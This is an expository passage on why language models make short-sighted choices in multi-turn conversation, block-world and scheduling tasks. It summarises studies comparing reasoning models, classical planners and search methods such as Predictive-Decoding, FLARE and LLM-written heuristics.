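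The team ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. When the instruction came in pieces over several messages, scores were 39% lower on average than when the models got it all at once. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original scores, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

The models could still do the tasks, but they did them much less reliably. Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation ten times. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

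One likely reason is that the models answered too soon. On the programming and mathematics tasks, they averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first gave a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. All 15 models showed a difference in this direction. This is only a correlation, and part of it could come from combining two tasks, if models tend to answer sooner on the harder one.

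A comparison that Laban and colleagues ran for another purpose gives stronger evidence. At the end of some conversations, the simulated user repeated every piece of the instruction in one message. The model then had all the information in one place, as in the single-message version, but its context also included the earlier conversation. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| Model | All pieces in one message | Pieces revealed gradually | Revealed gradually, then repeated at the end |
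|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

Repeating the instruction recovered about half of the loss. GPT-4o was still 14 points below its single-message score, and GPT-4o mini 18 points. The final message contained everything they needed, so the earlier conversation must have caused the remaining loss. The extra length may have contributed, but the models also seem to have built on their earlier answers instead of starting over. On several tasks, their answers grew longer with each attempt, and their correct programs were 27% longer than those they wrote after a complete instruction.

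Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) interpret the results differently in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that an early answer is a reasonable response to a vague request, because developers train models to be helpful and people dislike endless questions. They attribute the failures to the simulated user, who never objects to a mistaken guess and just adds the next detail, which the model treats as approval.

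They found the same problem in newer models. In their version of the test, GPT-5.2 scored about 91 when it received all the instructions at once and 48.5 when it received them gradually. Having another model rewrite the conversation as one complete request before GPT-5.2 answered raised the score to 72.6. A memory tool that retrieved earlier facts raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, so forgetting was not the main cause.

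Liu and colleagues take the success of rewriting as evidence that the models had misunderstood the user. But rewriting also removes the model's earlier guesses from its input, so the result fits the explanation of Laban and colleagues equally well. Liu and colleagues also argue that reasoning cannot supply details the user has left out. That explains why the first guesses are wrong, but not why the models still fail at the end of the conversation, when the user has revealed everything.

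An early guess resembles a greedy choice because it gives the user something immediately but can make the final result worse. Unlike a missed closing time, it doesn't remove any options. The model could discard the guess as soon as the next message contradicted it, and much of the damage comes from keeping it after that.

Reasoning protected models in the running-total task, but not in conversation. The two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. In the test by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning turned on fell from 94.7 to 60.8. This may be because a model can calculate a running total from the words alone and ignore its earlier totals, whereas its earlier answers in a conversation contain assumptions about what the user wants, and it has to work out which of them the user has accepted.

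### Finding the mistake

Finding a mistake seems to be harder for a model than correcting it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback but could often fix an error once given its location.

Some mistakes are easy to notice, such as when a program fails its tests or a path in a knowledge graph reaches a node with no useful links onward. A greedy choice in a schedule may produce no such sign, because every job still finishes and the schedule is valid. A model that checks only whether its plan works will therefore miss the mistake. In the small factory, the greedy schedule took 7.51 time units when 6.20 was possible, which the model could discover only by comparing it with a different schedule.

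Even when a greedy choice produces a sign that something is wrong, the sign may come too late. Someone who runs another errand first and finds the post office closed knows what went wrong but still can't post the parcel. A model that is only writing a plan can still fix the mistake before anyone acts on it. It can't change the tokens it has already generated, but it can write a revised plan that puts the parcel first.

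## Does reasoning before acting remove the problem?

A model that reasons before answering can replace a bad first step, but only if it detects the fault. To find the best plan, it also has to keep searching after finding one that works.

### Search written out as text

The Sussman anomaly is a puzzle from planning research with three blocks, A, B and C. At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Putting B on C first leaves A under two blocks, though it looks like the best opening move because it achieves half the goal at once.

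A model that reasons before answering might write:

1. B has to end up on C, and both are free. Move B onto C.
2. Now A has to go onto B, but A is at the bottom of the pile. Freeing it means taking B off again, so this is a bad start.
3. Go back to the original arrangement and move C to the table instead. Now nothing is on A.
4. Move B onto C, then A onto B. Both goals hold, so the plan works.

The answer then has three moves, while a model that acted on its first idea would need five. Line 1 is a greedy choice, and line 2 is a short rollout that reveals the problem with that choice. The model never deletes line 1, but everything it writes after line 2 depends on both lines, so the model is less likely to propose the same start again.

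This can fail at line 2 if the model doesn't detect the problem. It can also fail at line 3, where the model has to identify the current arrangement of blocks from text that now describes two. A search program stores each arrangement separately and can restore it exactly.

### What a reward for the final answer teaches

Most published text leaves out failed attempts, so a model sees relatively little writing that includes them in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can still encourage such writing. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a common method called group relative policy optimization to train models to plan for robots. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program scores them. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

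Suppose a model attempts the block puzzle eight times, with a reward of 1 for a correct plan and 0 otherwise. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. In the basic version of the method, every token in an attempt gets the same credit. If the successful attempts contain checks like line 2, training makes such checks more likely, even though nobody told the model to check.

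Sharing credit equally also means the model learns little about individual early steps. The bad move in line 1 gets as much credit as the correction in line 2. If a plan fails at step 40, training also discourages the 39 good steps before it. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, but slowly. If one opening leads to success 30% of the time and another 20%, it takes about 290 attempts with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. And if all eight attempts fail, as they often will on a hard problem, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them.

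The choice of reward matters too. If every valid plan earns 1, the five-move plan earns as much as the three-move plan, and the model has no reason to reconsider a wasteful opening. (Reinforcement learning had a similar side effect in the bandit games, where it raised scores but made one model greedier.)

Fan and colleagues rewarded progress, calculated using the length of a known solution, which lets a model learn from attempts that fail partway. Their models planned better under safety rules than much larger commercial ones, but had also been trained on verified plans beforehand, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Partial credit can also encourage greedy choices again. For example, if a reward counted the goals achieved so far, putting B on C first would earn a point immediately.

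### Competing with classical planners

Until recently, researchers had good evidence that language models could not plan. On PlanBench, a 2023 test set whose block puzzles have at most five blocks, the models of the time often failed, and they did worse when random strings replaced the familiar words. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; revised 2026) found that this evidence no longer applies to the newest models.

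The evaluation used 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The largest block puzzle had 477 blocks. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained a formal description of the task, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. A program called VAL checked whether each plan could be carried out and reached the goal. Three classical planners, run for comparison, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

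The table shows how many tasks each system solved. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three planners, won one of the competition's 2023 tracks. The last column is for tasks in which random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
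| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Run an elevator | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to their places | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. The other two planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204. Gemini therefore beat each planner individually, but not the three combined. Running all three on every task would have solved at least 253, the sum of the best planner's score in each domain.

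Sokoban is probably the best test for short-sighted moves, because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the goal unreachable. Gemini solved only a third of these tasks and Scorpion Maidu about half, although the models may also have failed because they lost track of the grid. The standard version of Spanner also has a trap, since the worker can't walk back for a spanner left behind. But the worker can avoid it simply by picking up every spanner on the way, and GPT-5 and Gemini both solved all 45 tasks.

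Random names hurt other models much more than Gemini. GPT-5 fell from 205 solved tasks to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar puzzles from its training. That doesn't explain its success, because its total fell by seven both in the four domains it never identified (from 141 to 134) and in the four it did (from 104 to 97).

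Many of the valid plans were long. Several had more than 200 steps, and an elevator plan by GPT-5 had 1,729. By the compounding formula from the previous section, a model would need an error rate below about 0.04% per step to have an even chance of writing a plan that long without a fatal mistake. Elevator plans are repetitive, which makes such accuracy easier to reach.

Corrêa and colleagues also estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. They report that the planners run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. On the tasks with random names, Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

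### How much of the improvement comes from reasoning?

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1 likely comes from training on problems that require reasoning. The two models differ in other ways, so a fairer test compares one model with and without reasoning. Goebel and Zips (2025) came close to this in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, which used 93 competition problems. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 58.1% without its thinking mode and 63.4% with it. Gemini 2 Flash solved 23.7%, and an experimental thinking version solved 35.5%.

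These gains amount to only five and eleven problems, but the comparison probably understates the value of reasoning. Every model was prompted to outline its strategy before giving the plan and to justify each action, so the versions without a thinking mode also reasoned a little. Both models are also nearly two years old.

Stronger evidence comes from a newer model on a task that resembles the path-star graph. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro twelve towers of blocks, described as a shuffled list of facts such as "b7 is on b4". To uncover one block, the model had to find the block above it, then the block above that, and so on to the top. With reasoning on, it made no errors in a plan of 619 actions, which required tracing a chain of about 300 blocks. With reasoning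 off, GPT-5.4 could trace arms of only seven nodes in the star graphs of Xu and colleagues. The tasks and models differ, but the gap is so large that written reasoning must account for much of it.

### A valid plan can still be wasteful

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so the 245 tasks that Gemini solved don't show that it planned efficiently. They say that finding a shortest plan is fundamentally harder and that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it.

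The models' plans do show signs of waste. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. If A is already on B and B is on C, and the goal is to add D on top, this approach takes five moves instead of one. GPT-5's 1,729-step elevator plan is another example. LAMA solved all 45 elevator tasks in at most 1,438 steps each, so GPT-5's plan was at least 20% longer than LAMA's for the same task.

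Unstacking everything undoes progress, so it isn't a greedy choice. But it never leads to a dead end, so a model can follow this recipe without looking ahead. A high score for valid plans can therefore partly reflect such recipes rather than foresight.

Bohnet and colleagues measured plan length directly. Each of their block problems has a known shortest plan, so they could count how often Gemini 3 Pro found it.

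| Problem set | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taller towers, one block to uncover | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Taller towers, more towers and more goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| More towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| More towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

In the first two sets, every valid plan was as short as possible. In the third, five valid plans were longer than necessary, one of them by 70%. This doesn't fit the team's description of an abrupt shift from perfect plans to complete failure as problems grow.

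The first three sets are unusually easy for a planner that doesn't look ahead, because the best immediate move never conflicts with the best overall plan. No two goal blocks share a tower, so removing whatever covers each goal block and then stacking the goal blocks in order gives the shortest plan.

The fourth set creates such a conflict. When a goal block comes off an old tower to expose another goal block beneath it, the shortest plan puts the first block straight onto the new tower. Setting it on the table first adds two actions. Of Gemini's 18 valid plans, 13 were 20% to 46% longer than necessary. With eight towers, for example, it used 110 actions when 84 were enough. Detours to the table could explain at most 16 of the 26 extra actions, so the model must have wasted at least 10 in other ways.

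The classical planners did badly in this study. A planner that guarantees shortest plans found none in the fourth set, even with two towers. LAMA, which doesn't guarantee shortest plans, found them for up to ten towers. With more towers, its plans became much longer than Gemini's, and from 22 towers on it found no plans. This seems to contradict the decisive advantage that Corrêa and colleagues describe. But the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, and they are general programs that aren't designed around the structure of these puzzles. A short program written for the first three sets could find a shortest plan for each problem in them almost instantly.

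### Searching or following a recipe

Gemini's token use suggests that it wasn't searching much. In its successful attempts, it wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, however long the plan was. A search through many alternatives would usually need more tokens per action as problems grow. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model was simulating a procedure step by step, using its reasoning as working memory. Summaries of that reasoning support this, including one in which the model lists the seven blocks above its target, then the three above another block, and then the moves that remove them.

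This helps explain the results in the fourth set. A model that carefully follows a known procedure will produce the shortest plan if the procedure is optimal and a longer one if it isn't. To do better, the model would have to compare several complete plans.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning models are unreliable when they do have to search. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, define a systematic search by three conditions. It takes only legal steps, it reaches a solution, and it contains no unnecessary steps. They contrast this with a "wandering" search that sometimes overlooks a branch, and model its chance of success as

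P(success) = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

Here d is the number of decisions on the way to a solution, m is the number of solutions, and q is the chance of not overlooking the necessary branch at a decision. If q is 0.95 and there are ten decisions, the search succeeds 63% of the time with one solution and almost always with ten solutions. With 50 decisions, those figures fall to 8% and 57%.

So a wandering search can look perfect on easy problems and then deteriorate quickly as problems get harder. The formula also suggests why valid plans are easier to find than shortest ones, since a task may have thousands of valid plans but only a few shortest. It treats solutions as independent, but real plans often start with the same steps, so overlooking one branch can rule out many of them at once.

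Lu and colleagues then looked for wandering in the reasoning of six models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. One task was to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, using each once, as in 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it found the answer. QwQ-32B, a smaller open model, repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. In other tasks, models returned to the wrong earlier state after a dead end, or stopped before they had covered all the possibilities.

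To measure how common this was, the team asked the models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. All six models missed a larger share as the number of orderings rose, and the smaller models got worse sooner. Listing every ordering is a stricter test than planning, which needs only one good solution. The researchers also made the models write their reasoning in a prescribed format, which may have caused some of the errors. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the newest ones may search more carefully.

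### Long tasks with feedback

Agents that work on software now complete tasks with very long sequences of actions, which seems inconsistent with the idea that errors make any long output fail. METR, which tests AI capabilities, times skilled people on each task and estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*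 (2026), the update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

If fatal mistakes happened at a constant rate per minute of human work, a 110-minute horizon would imply a rate of 0.63% per minute, and a 16-hour horizon would imply about 0.07%. To get from the shorter horizon to the longer one, models have to make far fewer mistakes or repair far more of them.

The pattern of failures also contradicts the idea that they are random slips. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5's success therefore depended much more on the task than on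 luck.

A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some earlier growth looks less impressive as a result, but recent growth has come at lengths where tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI.

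Success on these tasks is still weak evidence of foresight, because software gives an agent feedback while it works. The agent can run a program, read the error message and try something else. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent that chooses a bad file format in the first hour can discover this in the third and rewrite the code. In contrast, the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested had to write their entire plan before anything checked it. Some mistakes also can't be undone, as when a factory machine spends hours on the wrong job.

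Most of METR's software tasks can also be checked by a program, which makes similar tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR's November report included some tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

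Automatic checks can miss greedy planning too. A reward for finishing every job doesn't penalize a schedule that wastes time. As in the small factory, the waste shows only when the schedule is compared with a better one.

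## How much does search outside the model help?

A program outside the model can detect a wasteful plan by comparing it with alternatives. It needs a simulator to determine what follows an action and an evaluator to score the result. It also uses more computation than generating a single answer, and the extra computation alone can raise accuracy.

### Sampling a few futures before each step

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, add foresight using only the model itself. Their method, Predictive-Decoding, repeats four operations:

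1. The model writes several continuations, each containing the next step and a few steps after it.
2. The program gives each continuation a weight of exp(P/τ). P is the probability the model assigned to the continuation, and a smaller τ makes the weights differ more.
3. The program draws one continuation at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. It keeps only the first step of that continuation and starts again from there.

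Suppose that in the two-step tree from the first section, the model writes A with its first option (0.204) and B with its first option (0.36). With τ at 0.1, the weights are about 7.7 and 36.6, so the program chooses B 83% of the time, whereas greedy decoding always chooses A.

This method uses the model's own probabilities to score continuations that the model wrote, so it adds no new information. If the model assigns higher probability to whole plans that start with groceries, the method will still send the person to the supermarket first.

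The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The household tasks come from ALFWorld, the text simulation mentioned earlier.

| Task | Model | Ordinary generation | Predictive-Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 3 8B | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama 3 8B | 29.7 | 34.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Llama 3 8B | 44.3 | 57.3 |
| Household tasks | Llama 3.1 70B | 19.4 | 44.0 |
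| Planning puzzles | Llama 3.1 70B | 35.0 | 38.3 |

These gains took roughly 20 to 50 times as much computation. The share that came from looking further ahead depends on the task. On GSM8K, looking one step ahead raised accuracy to 77.0%, and looking six steps ahead added only 1.5 points. On HumanEval, looking one step ahead gave 45.1% and looking six steps ahead gave 57.3%, so nearly all of the improvement required looking more than one step ahead.

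Ma and colleagues also measured how often choosing the most probable step each time misses a clearly more probable answer. These cases, which they call myopic, made up 63% of GSM8K problems and 59% of MATH problems with Llama 3 8B. On GSM8K, the rate was 76.5% among wrong answers and 57.3% among correct ones, so missing a more probable answer is often harmless.

### A tree search that replans after every action

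Wang and colleagues, who blame early short-sighted choices for most failures on long tasks, designed FLARE to judge a first step by its simulated consequences. In the knowledge-graph experiments, each decision works as follows:

1. A language model shortlists up to eight actions.
2. The program simulates a path of up to three steps, using the known links of the graph to determine where each step leads.
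3. A language model scores the whole path by comparing it with other paths.
4. The program includes that score in the running average of every action on the path, so a good or bad ending changes the rating of the first step.
5. After 16 simulations, the program takes the first action with the highest average. It then discards the rest of the plan and searches again from the new position.

To decide which action to simulate next, the program uses almost the same formula as UCB in the bandit games:

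score = Q + 1.4 × √(log N / (n + 1))

Q is the action's average result, n is the number of simulations that have included it, and N is the total number of simulations so far.

Take the earlier question about which country a film's director was born in. Suppose the model's immediate scores are 0.9 for the link "country of origin" and 0.6 for "directed by". A single-step agent takes the first link, which is the trap. A small search might instead go like this:

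| Simulation | Path | Score for the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | country of origin | 0.2 |
| 2 | country of origin → shares a border with | 0.1 |
| 3 | directed by → born in → located in | 0.9 |
| 4 | directed by → studied at | 0.3 |
| 5 | directed by → nationality | 0.6 |

After two simulations, "country of origin" has an average of 0.15 and a formula score of 0.82. The untried "directed by" has a score of 1.17, so the program tries it next. After five simulations, the averages are 0.15 for "country of origin" and 0.60 for "directed by", which reverses the original preference. The agent moves to the director and runs a new search from there, without yet committing to "born in".

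FLARE did better than every simpler strategy on the three sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent across four models and two agent frameworks.

| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

Simple lookahead provides about half of FLARE's gain on each set. The other half may come from any or all of FLARE's deeper search, its additional simulations, and its use of a language model to judge complete paths instead of adding up scores for individual links. The conditions were also favorable because the simulator was exact and every graph contained a path to the answer.

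The results on household tasks are more mixed. On 200 ALFWorld tasks, adding FLARE to a standard agent that alternates reasoning and actions raised its success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%, a gain too large to be chance. But an agent trained with reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4%, a difference of less than one task.

This result weakens the claim that agents need explicit search. Wang and colleagues argue that better reasoning, even from reinforcement learning, is not enough for long tasks, yet the trained agent did as well as the one with a search program. They classify the trained agent as having partial lookahead. If that is right, the results support the more modest conclusion that an agent needs foresight but can get it from training.

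The evidence for replanning after every action is also weak. A tree search that committed to its whole plan reached 73.5%, about nine tasks out of 200 fewer than FLARE, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

### Learning from the best and worst simulated schedules

Simulating a factory schedule takes little compute because the processing times are known. Cao and Yuan's ReflecSched takes advantage of this by running a round of simulations whenever something changes, such as a new job arriving or a machine breaking down.

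The program simulates each schedule by picking one of 24 dispatching rules at random at every decision. It starts with long simulations to find future bottlenecks and then runs shorter ones. In the shortest, it forces each available assignment in turn to see what follows. At each simulation length, the language model receives the schedules with the shortest and longest completion times and writes a brief note on what separated them. The note stays in the prompt for later decisions until the next event makes it out of date. The simulations assume that no further jobs arrive and no more machines break down.

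ReflecSched produced a shorter schedule than direct prompting in 71% of comparisons. Cao and Yuan also compared ReflecSched with the best of the 24 rules for each problem, chosen after running them all. The average differences were 0.06% on the 20 larger problems and 0.93% on the 18 smaller ones, and neither was statistically significant. The sample is too small to show that the two are equal, but the results give no sign that the model found schedules that simple rules couldn't.

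Some of this performance may come from the simulator alone. A program without a language model could run the same simulations and choose the assignment with the best average result. Cao and Yuan's main comparisons do not include such a program, so we can't tell from them how much the written notes add to the simulations.

Other tests do show that the content of the notes matters. Swapping the guidance from the best and worst schedules severely reduced performance, and generic advice also did worse than the real notes. Running more simulations at a single level did not help. With 24 simulations in total, two levels of 12 worked better than one level of 24 or six levels of four.

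Comparing two extreme schedules can still lead to the wrong conclusion. In Cao and Yuan's illustration, which uses the small factory from the section on scheduling, the advice drawn from the simulations is to run operation 1a on the slower machine 2 so that machine 3 stays free. But the greedy schedule lost most of its time on machine 1, and the optimal schedule runs 1a on machine 3, so following this advice would rule out the optimal schedule.

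On the larger problems, ReflecSched used 124,000 tokens per problem compared with 146,000 for direct prompting, so its gains there did not come from more language-model computation. The notes let Cao and Yuan shorten the later prompts. On the smaller problems, it used more tokens than direct prompting, 48,000 compared with 23,000. ReflecSched's success contrasts with DynaSchedBench, where giving models a simulation tool barely improved their schedules.

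### Comparisons at equal computation

An easy way to use extra computation is to have the model answer the same problem several times and take the most common answer. With eight answers from Llama 3 8B, this vote reached 80.9% on GSM8K, while Predictive-Decoding, which looks ahead, reached 78.5% with nearly three times the computation. On the harder problems in MATH, Predictive-Decoding did slightly better, reaching 34.0% compared with 31.8% for the vote.

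Ma and colleagues ran a more revealing comparison using Math-Shepherd, a separate model trained to score solutions to mathematics problems. Every method in the table except the first used this evaluator on GSM8K. The second column gives the language model's computation relative to generating one ordinary answer, excluding the evaluator's computation, which adds less than 5%.

| Method | Computation | Accuracy |
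|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 1 | 70.4% |
| Complete answers, keeping the one with the best score | 8 | 85.9% |
| A* search | 13 | 83.6% |
| Tree of Thought | 15 | 82.0% |
| Predictive-Decoding | 33 | 87.9% |
| Guided decoding | 49 | 86.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 64 | 85.5% |
| Predictive-Decoding, larger budget | 64 | 89.9% |

Keeping the best of several complete answers gained 15.5 points, compared with 17.5 for Predictive-Decoding at its smaller budget, and used a quarter of the computation. It also beat Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes FLARE, which used eight times as much computation. On these problems, a good evaluator mattered far more than an elaborate search. Search became more useful as the budget grew. Ma and colleagues report that picking the best complete answer stopped improving, while Predictive-Decoding continued to gain.

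Wang and colleagues also compared strategies by the total number of tokens they used. With more tokens, beam search and lookahead improved at first but leveled off far below FLARE, and single-step choice hardly improved at all. FLARE's advantage therefore does not come only from using more tokens. But none of the three alternatives used FLARE's evaluator, so a fairer comparison would sample several complete paths and use that evaluator to choose one.

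One test shows how much FLARE relies on the model's immediate judgment. With Llama 3.1 8B in one framework, average accuracy over the three sets of questions was 64.1% with single-step choice and 74.9% with FLARE. Without the shortlist of promising actions, FLARE's accuracy fell to 69.5%, a loss of half the gain. FLARE could recover the lost accuracy without the shortlist, but it needed 61,000 tokens per question instead of 21,000. The model's immediate judgment is therefore useful for choosing which steps to simulate, even though it can mislead the model about which step is best.

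These comparisons mostly use models from 2024 that do not write long chains of thought. A reasoning model already tries and rejects some options in its own text, so the same search program might help it less.

### When the evaluator or the simulator is wrong

A search can only be as good as the scores it maximizes. In the film example, suppose the evaluator gives 0.8 to any path that ends in a country and 0.3 to anything else. The two "country of origin" paths would then average 0.80 and the three "directed by" paths 0.63, so the search would still make the original mistake of choosing "country of origin". More simulations would not help, because they would only estimate the same averages more precisely.

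A wider search can even make results worse. Suppose there is one good plan, and the evaluator has a 10% chance of mistakenly scoring any given bad plan above it. With one bad plan, the search picks a bad plan 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, that rises to 65% with ten bad plans and 88% with twenty.

Guided decoding is a search in which the model scores its own partial solutions. With Codex, an older OpenAI model, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 72.0% to 80.2%. With Llama 3 8B, it lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 63.9% despite using 16 times the computation. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to overconfident scores. When Math-Shepherd scored the partial solutions instead, guided decoding reached the 86.5% shown in the table.

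Unfinished plans are especially hard to score. In ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of partial plans correlated with human ratings at only 0.13. Showing the model three further steps raised the correlation to 0.29, which supports simulating further steps before judging a plan. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, the same change lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.42 to 0.38.

A simulator can also mislead the search by predicting the wrong future. *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* limits this risk by using the language model only to forecast how many orders will arrive soon and how many somewhat later. An exact simulator then computes how each assignment would affect the factory under those forecasts. The system's schedules had 6% to 21% less weighted lateness than the best of eight dispatching rules in ordinary job shops, and 22% to 46% less in flexible ones.

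In a separate test, the researchers kept the planner the same and changed only the forecast. Forecasts based on past arrivals alone had a correlation of 0.12 with what happened. When the prompt also included the model's recent forecasting errors, the correlation rose to 0.93 and the cost of the schedules fell by 41%.

In ordinary job shops, five optimization programs in the same benchmark had roughly twice the lateness of the dispatching rules. The researchers suggest that the programs did worse because they relied on wrong predictions of future arrivals. That can't be the full explanation, because the worst of the five made no predictions and optimized only for jobs that had already arrived.

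### Writing for a classical planner

The model can also write a heuristic for a classical planner, which then does the search. The heuristic is a short program that estimates how many steps remain from a given state. A common method, greedy best-first search, always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. Unlike a greedy agent, it keeps the other states in a queue and returns to them when a path fails. It applies only legal actions and stops only at the goal, so every plan it returns is valid. A poor heuristic can still make the search slow or the plan longer than necessary.

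Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked models for 25 heuristics in each of eight domains, tested them on small tasks and kept the best one for each domain. With heuristics from DeepSeek-R1, a basic planner written in Python solved 373 of 720 new tasks. A much faster planner solved 324 with the best of six standard heuristics. Generating all 200 of DeepSeek-R1's heuristics cost about $6.

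The advantage came from two domains. DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 66 Blocksworld tasks, compared with 44 for the standard heuristic, and 70 Spanner tasks, compared with 30. In the other six domains together, the standard heuristic solved more tasks, 250 to 237.

In Spanner, where the worker can't walk back, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic assigns a spanner to each loose nut and adds a large penalty if there are too few spanners. Walking past a needed spanner therefore raises the estimate sharply, even though it brings the worker closer to the nuts. Because the model put this long-term consequence into code, the planner could check for it in every state.

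Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, later extended the idea from single domains to a heuristic meant for any planning task. They had models repeatedly rewrite the heuristic, keeping the versions that solved more tasks or solved them faster. On domains not used to evolve it, the best version solved more tasks than the strongest human-designed heuristic. Each run cost $16 to $33 in model fees on average.

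Success still varies by model. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) covers problems in which large tasks break down into smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote heuristics that each solved 148 of 180 problems, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no working heuristic in five of six domains.

Greedy best-first search accepts any valid plan, however long. A* search returns a shortest plan if its heuristic never overestimates the number of steps left. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics and proofs that they meet this condition, and used the proof checker Lean to verify the proofs.

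For the elevator puzzle, the heuristic is 2W + R + F, where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number on board, and F is the number of other floors the elevator still has to visit. Each waiting passenger has to get on and off, each passenger on board has to get off, and reaching each floor takes at least one move. With two people waiting, one on board and four floors to visit, no plan can take fewer than 2 × 2 + 1 + 4 = 9 actions.

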